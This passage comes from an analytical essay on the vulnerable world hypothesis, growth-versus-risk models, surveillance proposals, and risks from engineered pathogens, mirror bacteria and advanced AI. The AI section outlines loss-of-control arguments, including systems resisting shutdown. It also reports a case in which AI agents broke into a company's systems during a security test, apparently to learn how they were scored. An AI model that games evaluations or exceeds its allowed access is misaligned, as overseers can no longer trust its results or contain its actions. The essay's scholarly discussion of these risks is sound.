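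The example shows that nuclear weapons are hard to make because of physics, not good policy, and nobody knew this when the research began. It does not show that any real technology is as easy to misuse as the imaginary bomb.

### The hypothesis

Informally, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless civilisation has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present world order, and it has three features:

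- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop a person or small group from doing something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

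"Devastation" means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's 8 billion people is 1.2 billion, which as a share of population is more than double the toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

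This threshold is far below human extinction. Bostrom also defines an existential version of the hypothesis, but he mostly uses the lower threshold because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic countermeasures. People might accept those even to prevent a catastrophe that humanity would survive. An argument for the ordinary version therefore concerns global catastrophic risk and leaves open whether the same technology could end humanity.

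Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question", though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. It would be hard to refute because it sets no deadline, so a safe century does not contradict it, and because he counts ideas, ideologies and institutional designs as technologies along with machines. The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed. A vulnerability can close again if people find an affordable defence, and strong enough policing or governance could prevent disaster even while it remains open.

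### Four ways to be vulnerable

The easy nuke illustrates what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that a few ill-intentioned people could cause it. As an invented example, suppose 1 in 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people has the skill and equipment to use some weapon. If 1 in a million of those 8 million would use it, there are 8 people who are both able and willing. This assumes that ability and willingness are unrelated, which may be wrong, since years of training might filter out some dangerous people and a determined group might recruit experts.

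Whether 8 people are too many depends on how much damage each can do. If each destroyed a city of 10 million, they would kill 80 million people, or 1 percent of humanity. That would be a catastrophe but well short of Bostrom's threshold, which would take 120 such cities. If each could release a germ that killed billions, one success would be enough to pass the threshold. To keep the total chance of a success below 1 percent, the police would need about a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each person.

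The same arithmetic explains why Bostrom expects little from making people less violent. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people, a billion or everyone, so the number of attackers needed for devastation could be anywhere from one to thousands. Halving the number of attackers helps only if it brings them below the number needed.

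In a "safe first strike" (Type-2a), only powerful actors such as states can cause the devastation, and the technology gives them a reason to do so. During the Cold War, both superpowers could hide missiles on submarines, so neither could expect to destroy the other's arsenal in a surprise attack. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whoever struck first would then survive relatively unharmed, so each side might attack for fear that the other would attack first. This world may not be wholly imaginary, since Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a time when American forces knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

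Devastation can also come from many small harms that add up (Type-2b). Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, so that ordinary emissions lead to 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of 3. Each person gains a little from an act that does a little damage, though nobody wants to destroy civilisation or has the power to do so. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent of income could tempt half the world's population. Moral improvement would again do little. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 percent of income to tempt them instead of 1, this would change their behaviour only if the gain lay between those two figures.

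In the remaining type, Type-0, responsible people use a technology with a hidden danger because they believe its benefits outweigh its harms. This can happen without malice or a bad incentive. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into "strange matter". Physicists consider this chance negligible, but their analysis could contain a mistake, as the yield calculation for the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test did. If a government goes ahead despite a known danger because it fears a rival will do so first, Bostrom classifies the case as a problem of incentives instead.

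These types call for different remedies. More careful calculation might prevent a laboratory accident, but it would not stop a terrorist. Watching every citizen might, but it would not stop a government that wanted to strike first. Three of the four types also depend partly on how people and states respond to a technology, which the picture of a black ball leaves out.

### What past inventions show

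A long run of safe inventions is some evidence that black balls are rare. To see how much, suppose that each draw has the same unknown chance q of being black, and that every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start (a uniform prior). Suppose also that the draws are exchangeable, meaning that a black ball is as likely to turn up early as late.

For a given q, the chance of n safe draws is (1 − q)^n. Averaged over all values of q, this comes to 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m safe draws is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m draws are safe after n safe ones, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one black ball among the next m is therefore

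m/(n + m + 1).

After 1,000 safe inventions, the chance that the next one is black is 1 in 1,002, and the chance that at least one of the next 100 is black is about 9 percent. If the number of inventions doubles, the chance that at least one of the new ones is black is almost exactly one half, however long the safe record was.

Much of this alarming result comes from the prior. A uniform prior gives no weight to the possibility that q is exactly zero, so it assumes from the start that a black ball will turn up if people draw for long enough. Suppose instead that there was initially an even chance that the urn held no black balls. After 1,000 safe draws, that chance has risen to 99.9 percent, and the chance of a black ball in the next 1,000 is about 1 in 2,000, compared with one half under the uniform prior and the same record.

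The result also depends on what counts as a draw, which the urn model does not determine. If each invention counts as one draw and the total stock of inventions grows by 3 percent a year, the stock doubles in about 23 years, which would mean an even chance of devastation by mid-century. If each year of human existence counts as one draw, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 for the next hundred years.

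The assumption of exchangeability is doubtful, and it can fail in either direction. Later inventions release more energy, spread faster and reach more people than earlier ones, so the safety of thousands of axes and ploughs may be weak evidence about engineered viruses. In that case the formula underestimates the danger. But researchers do not draw blindly. Bostrom suggests a more realistic urn in which a ball's texture gives some clue to its colour and strings tie some balls together, so that drawing one pulls out others. If people can recognise and avoid dangerous textures, or have become better at handling dangerous technologies, the formula overestimates the danger.

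The record of past inventions is safe only if it counts as failures just those that destroyed the civilisation that made them. European ships and weapons devastated the indigenous societies of the Americas and Australia, which Bostrom compares to a black ball that somebody else had drawn. The observation selection effect is a smaller worry here than it is for extinction, because most of humanity could survive a catastrophe at the 15 percent threshold and record it.

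### Inventions that protect

The main objection to the urn is that a ball's colour can depend on which other balls people have already drawn. An engineered virus is much less dangerous in a world with fast vaccines and clean indoor air. Suppose an urn holds two balls, a weapon and the defence against it, and the weapon is fatal without the defence. If people draw one ball at a time, they have an even chance of drawing the weapon first and dying, but they survive if they draw both at once. On this view, faster and broader research can be safer because it shortens the wait for the defence.

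This depends on every black ball having an antidote that people can find in time. Bostrom accepts that defences matter and recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. But he doubts that every weapon has a defence, and thinks nuclear weapons may not have one. Even after researchers discover a vaccine, companies have to manufacture it and governments have to distribute it, and faster research does not speed up these steps as much as it speeds up discovery.

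Economists have turned the objection into a model. In a first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner (2019) proposed that existential risk might follow an inverted U, rising as technology advances and then falling as people become rich enough to pay for safety. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution. The economist Philip Trammell later joined the project, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) set out equations that show how growth could reduce risk. In the latest version, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

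The model starts from the hazard rate, which is the yearly rate μ from the survival bound, now allowed to change over time. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where the cumulative hazard H is the hazard rate added up over time.

In the simplest case, the hazard depends only on the level of technology. The risk from any stretch of technological history is the hazard at that level multiplied by the time spent there, so people who pass through it twice as fast face half the cumulative hazard. If progress froze at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe would reach 63 percent after 1,000 years and keep rising towards certainty. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough for the cumulative hazard to stay finite. If it does, faster growth brings safety sooner. Otherwise, a temporary burst of growth makes no difference,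 but a permanent acceleration can sometimes make the cumulative hazard finite and survival possible.

Nothing so far explains why the hazard should fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this hope may seem naive if technology has raised the hazard up to now, and they credit the philosopher David Thorstad with pointing out how rarely anyone has defended it. Their own defence is that people choose how much safety to buy. Let A be the level of technology, which is also the most a society could consume, and let x be the fraction of this that it does consume. The remainder, 1 − x, is what it gives up for safety, either by paying for protection or by forgoing risky products. The hazard is

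δ = c · A^α · x^β,

where c is a constant, α measures how much technology raises the hazard, and β measures how much restraint lowers it. They assume that β is greater than both α and 1. In their numerical example α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume the same fraction as before, the hazard doubles. If they keep their consumption at its old level and spend all the new wealth on safety, x halves and the hazard falls to half of what it was.

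Richer societies choose more safety because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and a catastrophe would destroy a more valuable life. The parameter γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1.5, doubling consumption reduces the value of a further dollar to about 35 percent of what it was. A poor society in the model spends nothing on safety, so its hazard rises with its technology. Beyond a certain level of wealth, it starts to give up consumption for safety, and eventually the hazard falls. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety" and finds the same idea in earlier work by the economist Charles Jones.

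Long-term survival is possible in the model only if γ is greater than 1. With a lower value, people keep finding extra consumption so attractive that the hazard never falls to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point to evidence that the real value is above 1, and they use 1.5. They set today's hazard at about 0.1 percent a year and let it rise for roughly another 25 years. Their formulas imply that, in the long run, the hazard falls by about 0.4 percent a year, while consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year instead of the 2 percent possible without safety spending. The chance of surviving forever, from today, is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

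These figures are illustrative, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some inputs to match a commonly cited risk estimate and others to make the curve easy to see. But the figures show that even in a model favourable to growth, a large acceleration can bring only a small safety benefit.

### When speed adds to the danger

The urn does not fit the equation above very well, because its danger comes from drawing a ball, while the equation's comes from living with what people have already drawn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the first transition risk, or "draws from Bostrom's urn", and the second state risk. If every new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, faster growth brings the same draws forward without changing the total risk, and only stopping before the dangerous draws would reduce it. If introducing many technologies at once is more dangerous than introducing them one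 after another, faster growth adds to the risk.

Most technologies probably carry both state risk and transition risk. Suppose that existing technology adds a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, and that new technology adds 0.1 percent a year multiplied by the square of the speed of progress, measured in steps a year. At one step a year, each step carries a total risk of 0.2 percent. The total rises to 0.25 percent at half that speed, because the state risk per step doubles, and also at twice that speed, because the transition risk per step doubles. The safest speed in this invented case is one step a year. This is how the risk-minimising growth rate in the 2025 version can be positive without being unlimited.

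Safety spending can widen the range in which acceleration helps, but this is partly because one effort in the 2024 model can cover several dangers at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which protects against diseases from many laboratories as easily as from one. Every laboratory has to buy its own protective equipment, by contrast.

Recent work on AI uses the same division. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), slower progress prolongs state risk at each level of capability but gives safety research more time to reduce later hazards. The main scenario assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, with half the cumulative hazard coming from state risk. Whether delay helps therefore depends on how quickly safety research reduces hazard, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) acknowledges that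 nobody has measured this rate.

The argument for growth is weakest in assuming that a single planner chooses how much to spend on safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2019 draft, one commenter objected that fear of being conquered can motivate states to spend on dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". This is the same problem as the safe first strike. Two rich countries may each want more safety and still build weapons that endanger them both. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result, but think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting.

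They also assume that all technologies speed up together. In one of their examples, dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures improve at their old pace, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Their model is therefore a good reason to doubt that stopping all progress would be safe, but it does not show that speeding up any particular technology would be safe.

### Surveillance and world government

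Bostrom considers a general halt to technological development unrealistic and thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He also expects little from changing people's motives, so he proposes changing the other two features of the semi-anarchic condition. States would need policing good enough to stop almost any individual from carrying out an act of mass destruction, and the world would need governance strong enough to stop states from doing the same.

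To show what such policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. Software analyses the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious activity, and they can send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom estimates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. He argues that governments that wait for a clear threat could act too late, because a surveillance system takes years to build, whereas a blogger might explain an easy method of mass murder within days of a scientific publication. Governments might therefore build the system early and leave most of it switched off.

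A system like this would have to be extremely accurate. In the invented example of 8 attackers among 8 million capable people, a test that wrongly flagged 1 innocent person in 1,000 would flag about 8,000 of them, or 1,000 for each attacker. Bostrom imagines that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept the imprisonment of 100 innocent people for every real plotter. To meet even that standard, the test could wrongly flag no more than 1 capable person in 10,000. If the police had to screen all 8 billion people, the limit would be 1 in 10 million.

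The economist Robin Hanson has argued that world government would create a risk of collective suicide. When one of many states makes a ruinous choice, the others may survive, but one such choice by a world government could destroy everyone. Bostrom also worries that if a harmful ideology captured such a government, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative, and political progress could end permanently.

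Permanent tyranny could count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's own definition, since it would permanently curtail humanity's potential, whereas the devastation he wants to prevent might kill 15 percent of people and leave the rest to recover. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of devastation, and surveillance would halve it. If permanent tyranny were exactly as bad as devastation, surveillance would be worth having only if it raised the chance of tyranny by less than 5 percentage points. If tyranny were worse, the limit would be lower. Nobody has reliable figures for either side of this comparison.

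Controls on research could also block defences. A cheaper method of enriching uranium, for instance, could serve both power stations and bombs. If an international agreement banned it, energy companies would probably comply, while a government that wanted weapons might carry on in secret. The ban would stop the peaceful use more effectively than the dangerous one. This objection applies more strongly to broad controls than to measures aimed at a specific hazard, such as checks on people who handle deadly viruses.

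Bostrom is cautious about his own proposals. He warns that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way, and he suggests designs in which several independent bodies would have to agree before anyone could see the data. He also notes that better domestic surveillance might make wars between states more likely. He acknowledges saying almost nothing about the disadvantages, partly because they are already well known, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them. He presents the argument as one reason for stronger policing and governance, and its strength depends on how probable the vulnerable world hypothesis is.

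Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures. Governments could require background checks in some biological laboratories, and a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own machines. These steps avoid most of the objections to mass surveillance and world government. But he cautions that they would protect against only some of the possible black balls, and perhaps only for a time.

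## Three technologies said to be without precedent: engineered pathogens, mirror bacteria and advanced AI

Whether any real technology comes close to a black ball depends on its biology or engineering. Researchers have named engineered pathogens, mirror bacteria (microbes whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life) and advanced AI as candidates. The argument is that each would remove a limit that has so far helped keep disasters survivable. The evidence for this varies widely among the three, as does the case for calling the danger unprecedented.

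### Engineered pathogens

Natural diseases kill on an enormous scale but rarely wipe out a species. According to Beckstead and Ord, smallpox killed more than 300 million people in the first half of the twentieth century. Yet disease played a part in fewer than 4 percent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

Beckstead and Ord explain this by natural selection, since a germ that was deadly and contagious enough would run out of hosts. Biologists often describe the limit as a trade-off between killing quickly and spreading widely. If a sick person infects one other person every two days, an illness that lasts ten days leads to five new infections. One that kills in two days leads to only one, which barely sustains the epidemic. Milder variants therefore tend to displace those that kill quickly. Genetic engineers could escape the limit because they can choose a germ's traits without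 waiting for it to win this competition.

The natural limit is looser than this account implies. Selection favours whatever spreads best at the moment, regardless of the host species' future. Lethality also does little to reduce a germ's spread if death comes after most of the transmission. Without treatment, HIV kills almost everyone it infects, but usually only after years in which they can pass it on. This is why Martin Rees and others who fear an engineered pandemic worry about delayed symptoms as well as lethality and contagiousness.

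A second objection is that engineered germs may be less dangerous because their designers cannot avoid every trade-off. Some trade-offs come from the way a germ works rather than from competition, so a change that helps a virus in one respect may damage it in another. Selection would also resume once the germ was loose, and milder variants might then become more common. But evolution could also make the germ more harmful. George Church, a pioneer of synthetic biology, counted it among the dangers because biological agents can "spread rapidly world-wide and evolve on their own".

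Australian researchers accidentally made the mousepox virus more lethal and published the result in 2001. Beckstead and Ord report that the modified virus killed 60 percent even of the mice that were immune to the original. By 2003 a team led by Mark Buller had raised the figure to 100 percent, but the same research also produced treatments that protected the animals. The accident is good evidence that researchers can sharply increase a virus's lethality without meaning to, but it is not evidence about contagiousness.

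The second episode involved H5N1 bird flu, which has killed about half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spreads from person to person. In 2012 two teams published experiments in which they had modified the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. In one experiment, none of the ferrets that caught the modified virus through the air died. The mousepox work increased lethality and the ferret work increased spread, but neither showed that a virus can have both to an extreme degree.

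Supporters of the H5N1 research said it improved understanding of how influenza adapts to new hosts and helped with vaccines and disease surveillance. Opponents replied that making the virus more contagious did little for vaccine development, and that laboratories often sequence natural samples too late for the results to serve as a warning. They also pointed out that a mutation's effect depends on which others are present, so a finding in one strain may not hold in another. This last point weakens the argument for the benefits, but also the fear that anyone could easily apply the published results to a different virus.

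Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), who were among the first members of the United States' advisory board on biosecurity, look back on the dispute in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*. They came to think that well-informed people could not agree because the questions were partly about values. Loose language made the disagreement worse, since people used "gain of function" both for routine experiments and for ones that might produce a dangerous germ.

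Human skill is another limit, which Joy left out when he warned of the spread of knowledge. Chatbots have since made knowledge even easier to get. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much chatbots help beginners with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the end product. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only ordinary internet resources, while the other 77 also had the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off.

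Four people in the chatbot group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). There were too few successes to measure the effect precisely, and the results are compatible with chatbots having cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The chatbot group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

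Chatbots help novices far more when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), they raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, a fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. On a test of long written answers about virology, however, novices with chatbots scored about the same as those without. The contrast with the laboratory trial counts against Joy's claim that knowledge would be enough, because people who can get the right instructions may still be unable to keep cells alive.

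The trial offers only limited reassurance. It covers models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. A determined group could also take longer than eight weeks or recruit someone with training, but it would have to keep the work secret and find a laboratory and materials, which the participants received free. Nine of the 153 beginners, about 6 percent, completed the core sequence, so if many people had the same facilities, some would succeed.

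Engineered pathogens are only partly unprecedented. Doctors have long experience of natural epidemics, and measures such as isolating patients do not depend on where a virus came from. There is also a record of laboratory accidents. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, cite a count of roughly 70 incidents worldwide between 1975 and 2016 in which human action exposed people to high-risk pathogens, mostly by accident. They think the true number is higher. People can learn from these smaller failures, but no such record exists for a germ that is far deadlier than any natural pandemic and just as contagious. In 2014 Beckstead and Ord still considered natural pandemics the greater threat.

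### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. The reverse forms would work equally well with one another. For example, a mirror enzyme (an enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction) would do the same job on mirror-image molecules as the ordinary version does on ordinary ones, but it would fit ordinary molecules badly.

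A mirror bacterium would be a cell with the handedness of all its molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, but a laboratory might be able to. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and every molecule would have to be reversed at once. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) thought making one was at least a decade away and would need large investments. Cooper and Sweere say it could plausibly happen within a few decades, though no one has yet assembled a living cell of either handedness from non-living parts. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that the ability to do so was growing.

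Mirror bacteria would escape a limit imposed by the chemistry that all living things share. Bacteria have enemies that recognise them by the shape of their molecules. The viruses that infect bacteria could not reproduce in a mirror cell, because the cell's machinery could not read the viruses' genes. Single-celled predators might swallow mirror bacteria but would struggle to digest them. Many of the natural antibiotics that microbes use against each other would probably fail.

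The human immune system also depends on molecular shape at more than one stage. Receptors first detect molecules typical of bacteria and trigger an initial response. Other cells then cut bacterial proteins into fragments and display them, which helps start the production of antibodies and other tailored defences. Almost all the molecules that trigger the initial response are chiral, so receptors might not detect mirror versions. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted cutting and have not reliably triggered antibody production. Cooper and Sweere compare the likely result with rare inherited disorders that disable one part of the immune system. At least 40 percent of patients with the two disorders they describe die, even with aggressive treatment, and mirror bacteria would probably evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables.

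Reversed chemistry would also be a handicap. A mirror bacterium could not easily use most of the sugars and amino acids in nature, because they would have the wrong handedness, so it would have to live largely on nutrients that have no handedness. Some common laboratory bacteria can do this, but mirror bacteria would probably grow more slowly than their ordinary competitors.

Mirror bacteria would spread only if they divided faster than they died. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary bacteria in a pond divide once a day on average and die at the same rate, so their population is stable. Mirror bacteria, short of food, divide only 0.4 times a day. If predators and viruses cause 70 percent of the ordinary deaths and cannot kill mirror bacteria, the mirror bacteria die at a rate of 0.3 a day and their population grows by about 10 percent a day. If predators and viruses cause only 30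 percent of the ordinary deaths, the mirror bacteria die at a rate of 0.7 a day and their population dies out.

Adamala and colleagues, a group of 38 scientists, concluded that they could not rule out mirror bacteria invading many ecosystems and causing deadly infections in people and in a large share of other animals and plants. Most of the group had been sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Even a less versatile mirror bacterium might do irreversible harm. An accompanying technical report, quoted by the journalist Hanks in *The Debrief*, added that some vulnerable species might die out and that the loss of dependent or supporting species could badly damage ecosystems. The group advised against making mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they were safe.

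The Science article did not predict human extinction, although Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, describes its warning as one of an existential risk to humanity, and Imperiale and Casadevall read it the same way. Their reading goes further than the evidence presented. A bacterium that infected people and crops worldwide could cause a catastrophe without killing everyone, and recovery would depend partly on how well people could protect themselves and their food.

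The most direct scientific challenge comes from *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), a preprint that models how mirror organisms would compete for food within existing ecosystems. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* concluded from new modelling that natural cells would outcompete mirror ones in the wild. Scientists who worked on the technical report have replied that the preprint's result holds in general only if handedness makes no difference to death rates. Predators and viruses cause much of the death in many environments, so that assumption removes the advantage that worries these scientists, which is that mirror bacteria could escape such enemies. They also point to supplementary models in which mirror versions of photosynthetic bacteria, which make their own food from carbon dioxide, could invade if this escape outweighed their other handicaps.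 The preprint therefore narrows the conditions for an invasion without excluding it, and measuring how bacteria die in particular habitats would do more to resolve the question than another general model.

The immune argument also has exceptions. The outer coat of the anthrax bacterium contains an amino acid in the mirror form, and a vaccine based on that coat has produced antibodies. Imperiale and Casadevall conclude from this that the immune system is "not completely defenseless", though they would not want to rely on the defences that remain. Some biologists add that a mirror germ's toxins and the molecules it uses to attach to human cells would not work on ordinary bodies. Cooper and Sweere agree, but reply that bacteria often enter through small injuries and could do harm just by multiplying unchecked.

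Chemists can investigate some of these questions without making a mirror cell, because an ordinary antibiotic should act on a mirror bacterium exactly as the mirror version of the antibiotic acts on an ordinary bacterium. *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* applied this test to four approved antibiotics. Their mirror versions had little or no effect on ordinary bacteria, so the originals would probably fail against mirror bacteria. Some other antibiotics have no relevant handedness and should still work. The same study found that fragments of mirror protein could produce strong antibody responses when researchers attached them to a carrier protein and gave them with a substance that stimulates the immune system. But this is weaker evidence about how an unvaccinated person would respond to the whole organism.

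Experts who met in Washington in September 2025 disagreed about much of this. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of that workshop, lists as open questions whether mirror organisms could survive in nature, whether predators could eat them, and how quickly immune systems would respond. Some participants also warned that survivorship bias may make invasion look easier than it is, because biologists know much more about the organisms that established themselves than about those that failed. Zhu (2025), whose laboratory at Westlake University in China studies mirror-image molecules, complained that discussion had moved abruptly to calls for hard limits on basic research while so many questions remained unanswered.

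Much of the case for danger still comes from people who issued the original warning. Cooper was one of the 38, and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up to promote discussion of the risks, which also requested the National Academies workshop. Imperiale and Casadevall are a useful check because they were not among the 38. They used three tests they had developed for dangerous research on germs: whether the work addresses an important problem, whether suitable experts have discussed it, and whether anyone can minimise its risks. Mirror molecules largely passed, but mirror organisms failed because other methods could supply the useful molecules and nobody knew how to make the organisms safe.

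They also raise the possibility that mirror organisms already exist. Most microbes have never grown in a laboratory, and some might conceivably fail to grow there because they are mirror organisms. If so, living things have coped with mirror life for a very long time, and their survival would be evidence about its risks, just as Earth's survival of cosmic rays is evidence about the risks of particle accelerators. Imperiale and Casadevall stress that there is no evidence for such microbes, and the current consensus is that none exist.

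Of the three technologies, mirror bacteria are the clearest example of an unprecedented risk. There has been no milder outbreak to learn from, and mirror bacteria would lack the chemistry that all known life has shared since its earliest ancestors. But the comparison with Pandora's box fits poorly in one respect, because scientists can study much of the danger beforehand. They have studied mirror molecules for decades, and they can learn about immune failure from patients and about invasions from ordinary species. The discussion also began before anyone had done the dangerous experiment, whereas the H5N1 dispute began afterwards.

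### Advanced AI

Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, discuss three ways AI might lead to catastrophe: people could use it as a weapon, competition to develop it could destabilise relations between states, or people could lose control of it. They consider only loss of control new to AI, since nuclear weapons already brought the other two dangers. If they are right, a country that uses AI to design better missiles is adding to a kind of danger that already exists, and the case for treating AI as unprecedented depends on whether people could lose control of it.

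The worry about advanced AI is that a system could pursue a goal by steps that its makers did not choose and would have forbidden. Most machines have been unable to choose between different means to an end. A bomb, for example, cannot work around attempts to defuse it. The danger could grow because AI systems are software, so one dangerous system could become many copies, and because a system good at AI research could help to build more capable successors.

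Vold and Harris found that writers rarely set out the argument for loss of control explicitly, so they reconstructed it. In a slightly shortened form, it runs:

1. It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over every other form of intelligence.
2. If a system has such an advantage over humans, people may be unable to control it.
3. How intelligent a system is does not determine what goals it has.
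4. AI systems are likely to adopt certain intermediate goals that conflict with human interests.
5. It is therefore possible to build AI systems that pose an existential threat to humanity.

The third step, known as the orthogonality thesis, allows for a system that is very good at finding means to a worthless or harmful end. The fourth step relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that very different final goals call for some of the same means. A system trying to prove theorems and one trying to sell shoes could both do better with more computing power, and neither could finish its task if somebody switched it off.

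The conclusion is weaker than it may appear, because it concerns only what could be built, and many terrible things could be built. The second step is also ambiguous. "People may be unable to control it" could mean that nobody yet knows whether control would succeed, but that ignorance does not show that an uncontrollable system is possible. The appeal to orthogonality has a similar weakness. Intelligence and goals may be logically independent, but developers do not choose goals at random, and a system trained to be helpful may be much more likely to have acceptable goals than harmful ones. Defenders of the argument need to add evidence about the systems that companies are likely to build before it gives reason for alarm.

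Many defenders once supported the first step by appealing to an "intelligence explosion." The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself, which could then do the same. Whether this leads to runaway growth depends on how much each generation improves on the last. If every generation were 10 percent more capable than the one before, the fiftieth would be more than 100 times as capable as the first. If the gains halved each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, capability would level off at about 21 percent above where it began.

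The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has speculated that all forms of intelligence might meet a "wall-of-complexity" as problems become exponentially harder. The philosopher David Chalmers listed other obstacles, such as a shortage of resources for upgrades or a system with no inclination to improve itself. Vold and Harris reply that the argument requires only that these obstacles might be absent. That supports a conclusion about what is possible, but leaves open how fast AI would improve, which matters most to anyone who has to keep control of it. They also note that more recent versions of the argument do not require an explosion, since a system could gain a decisive advantage in other ways.

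Specialists have long disagreed about whether these risks deserve attention. In 2009 about 20 leading AI researchers met under the auspices of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. One group reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control, but wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Beckstead and Ord criticised the group for giving no reasons for its scepticism and not inviting anyone who held the opposite view.

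When Vold and Harris wrote in 2021, the argument was almost wholly theoretical, and AI systems could do only particular kinds of task. Companies now sell general-purpose systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking a security test had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. This resembles the fourth step of the argument, since the agents seem to have adopted an intermediate aim that their developers did not want. The case is much weaker evidence for the first two steps, because the agents were far from having a decisive advantage over humanity.

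In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead compare AI with electricity and other general-purpose technologies, which changed the world over decades. In their view, people confuse progress in AI methods with progress in using them. After researchers invent a method, companies have to build reliable products from it, and then customers have to change how they work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, as in medicine, because of safety rules and caution.

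Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that control depends on giving a superhuman system exactly the right goals. They expect people to control AI as they do other hazardous technology, through audits, monitoring, restricted access and mechanisms that shut a system down when it fails. A system that misinterpreted its instructions disastrously would probably do so in small tasks too, and nobody would then put it in charge of important ones. On this view, AI can cause serious harm but still allows trial and error, so it does not belong to a class of technologies for which the usual methods are useless.

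The novice trial supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because it found the kind of gap between ability and effect that they describe. AI models had performed strongly on biology tests, yet access to them made no clear difference to whether beginners finished the laboratory work. However, the trial measured only how well chatbots help untrained people with manual work, and it could not test a prediction about several decades.

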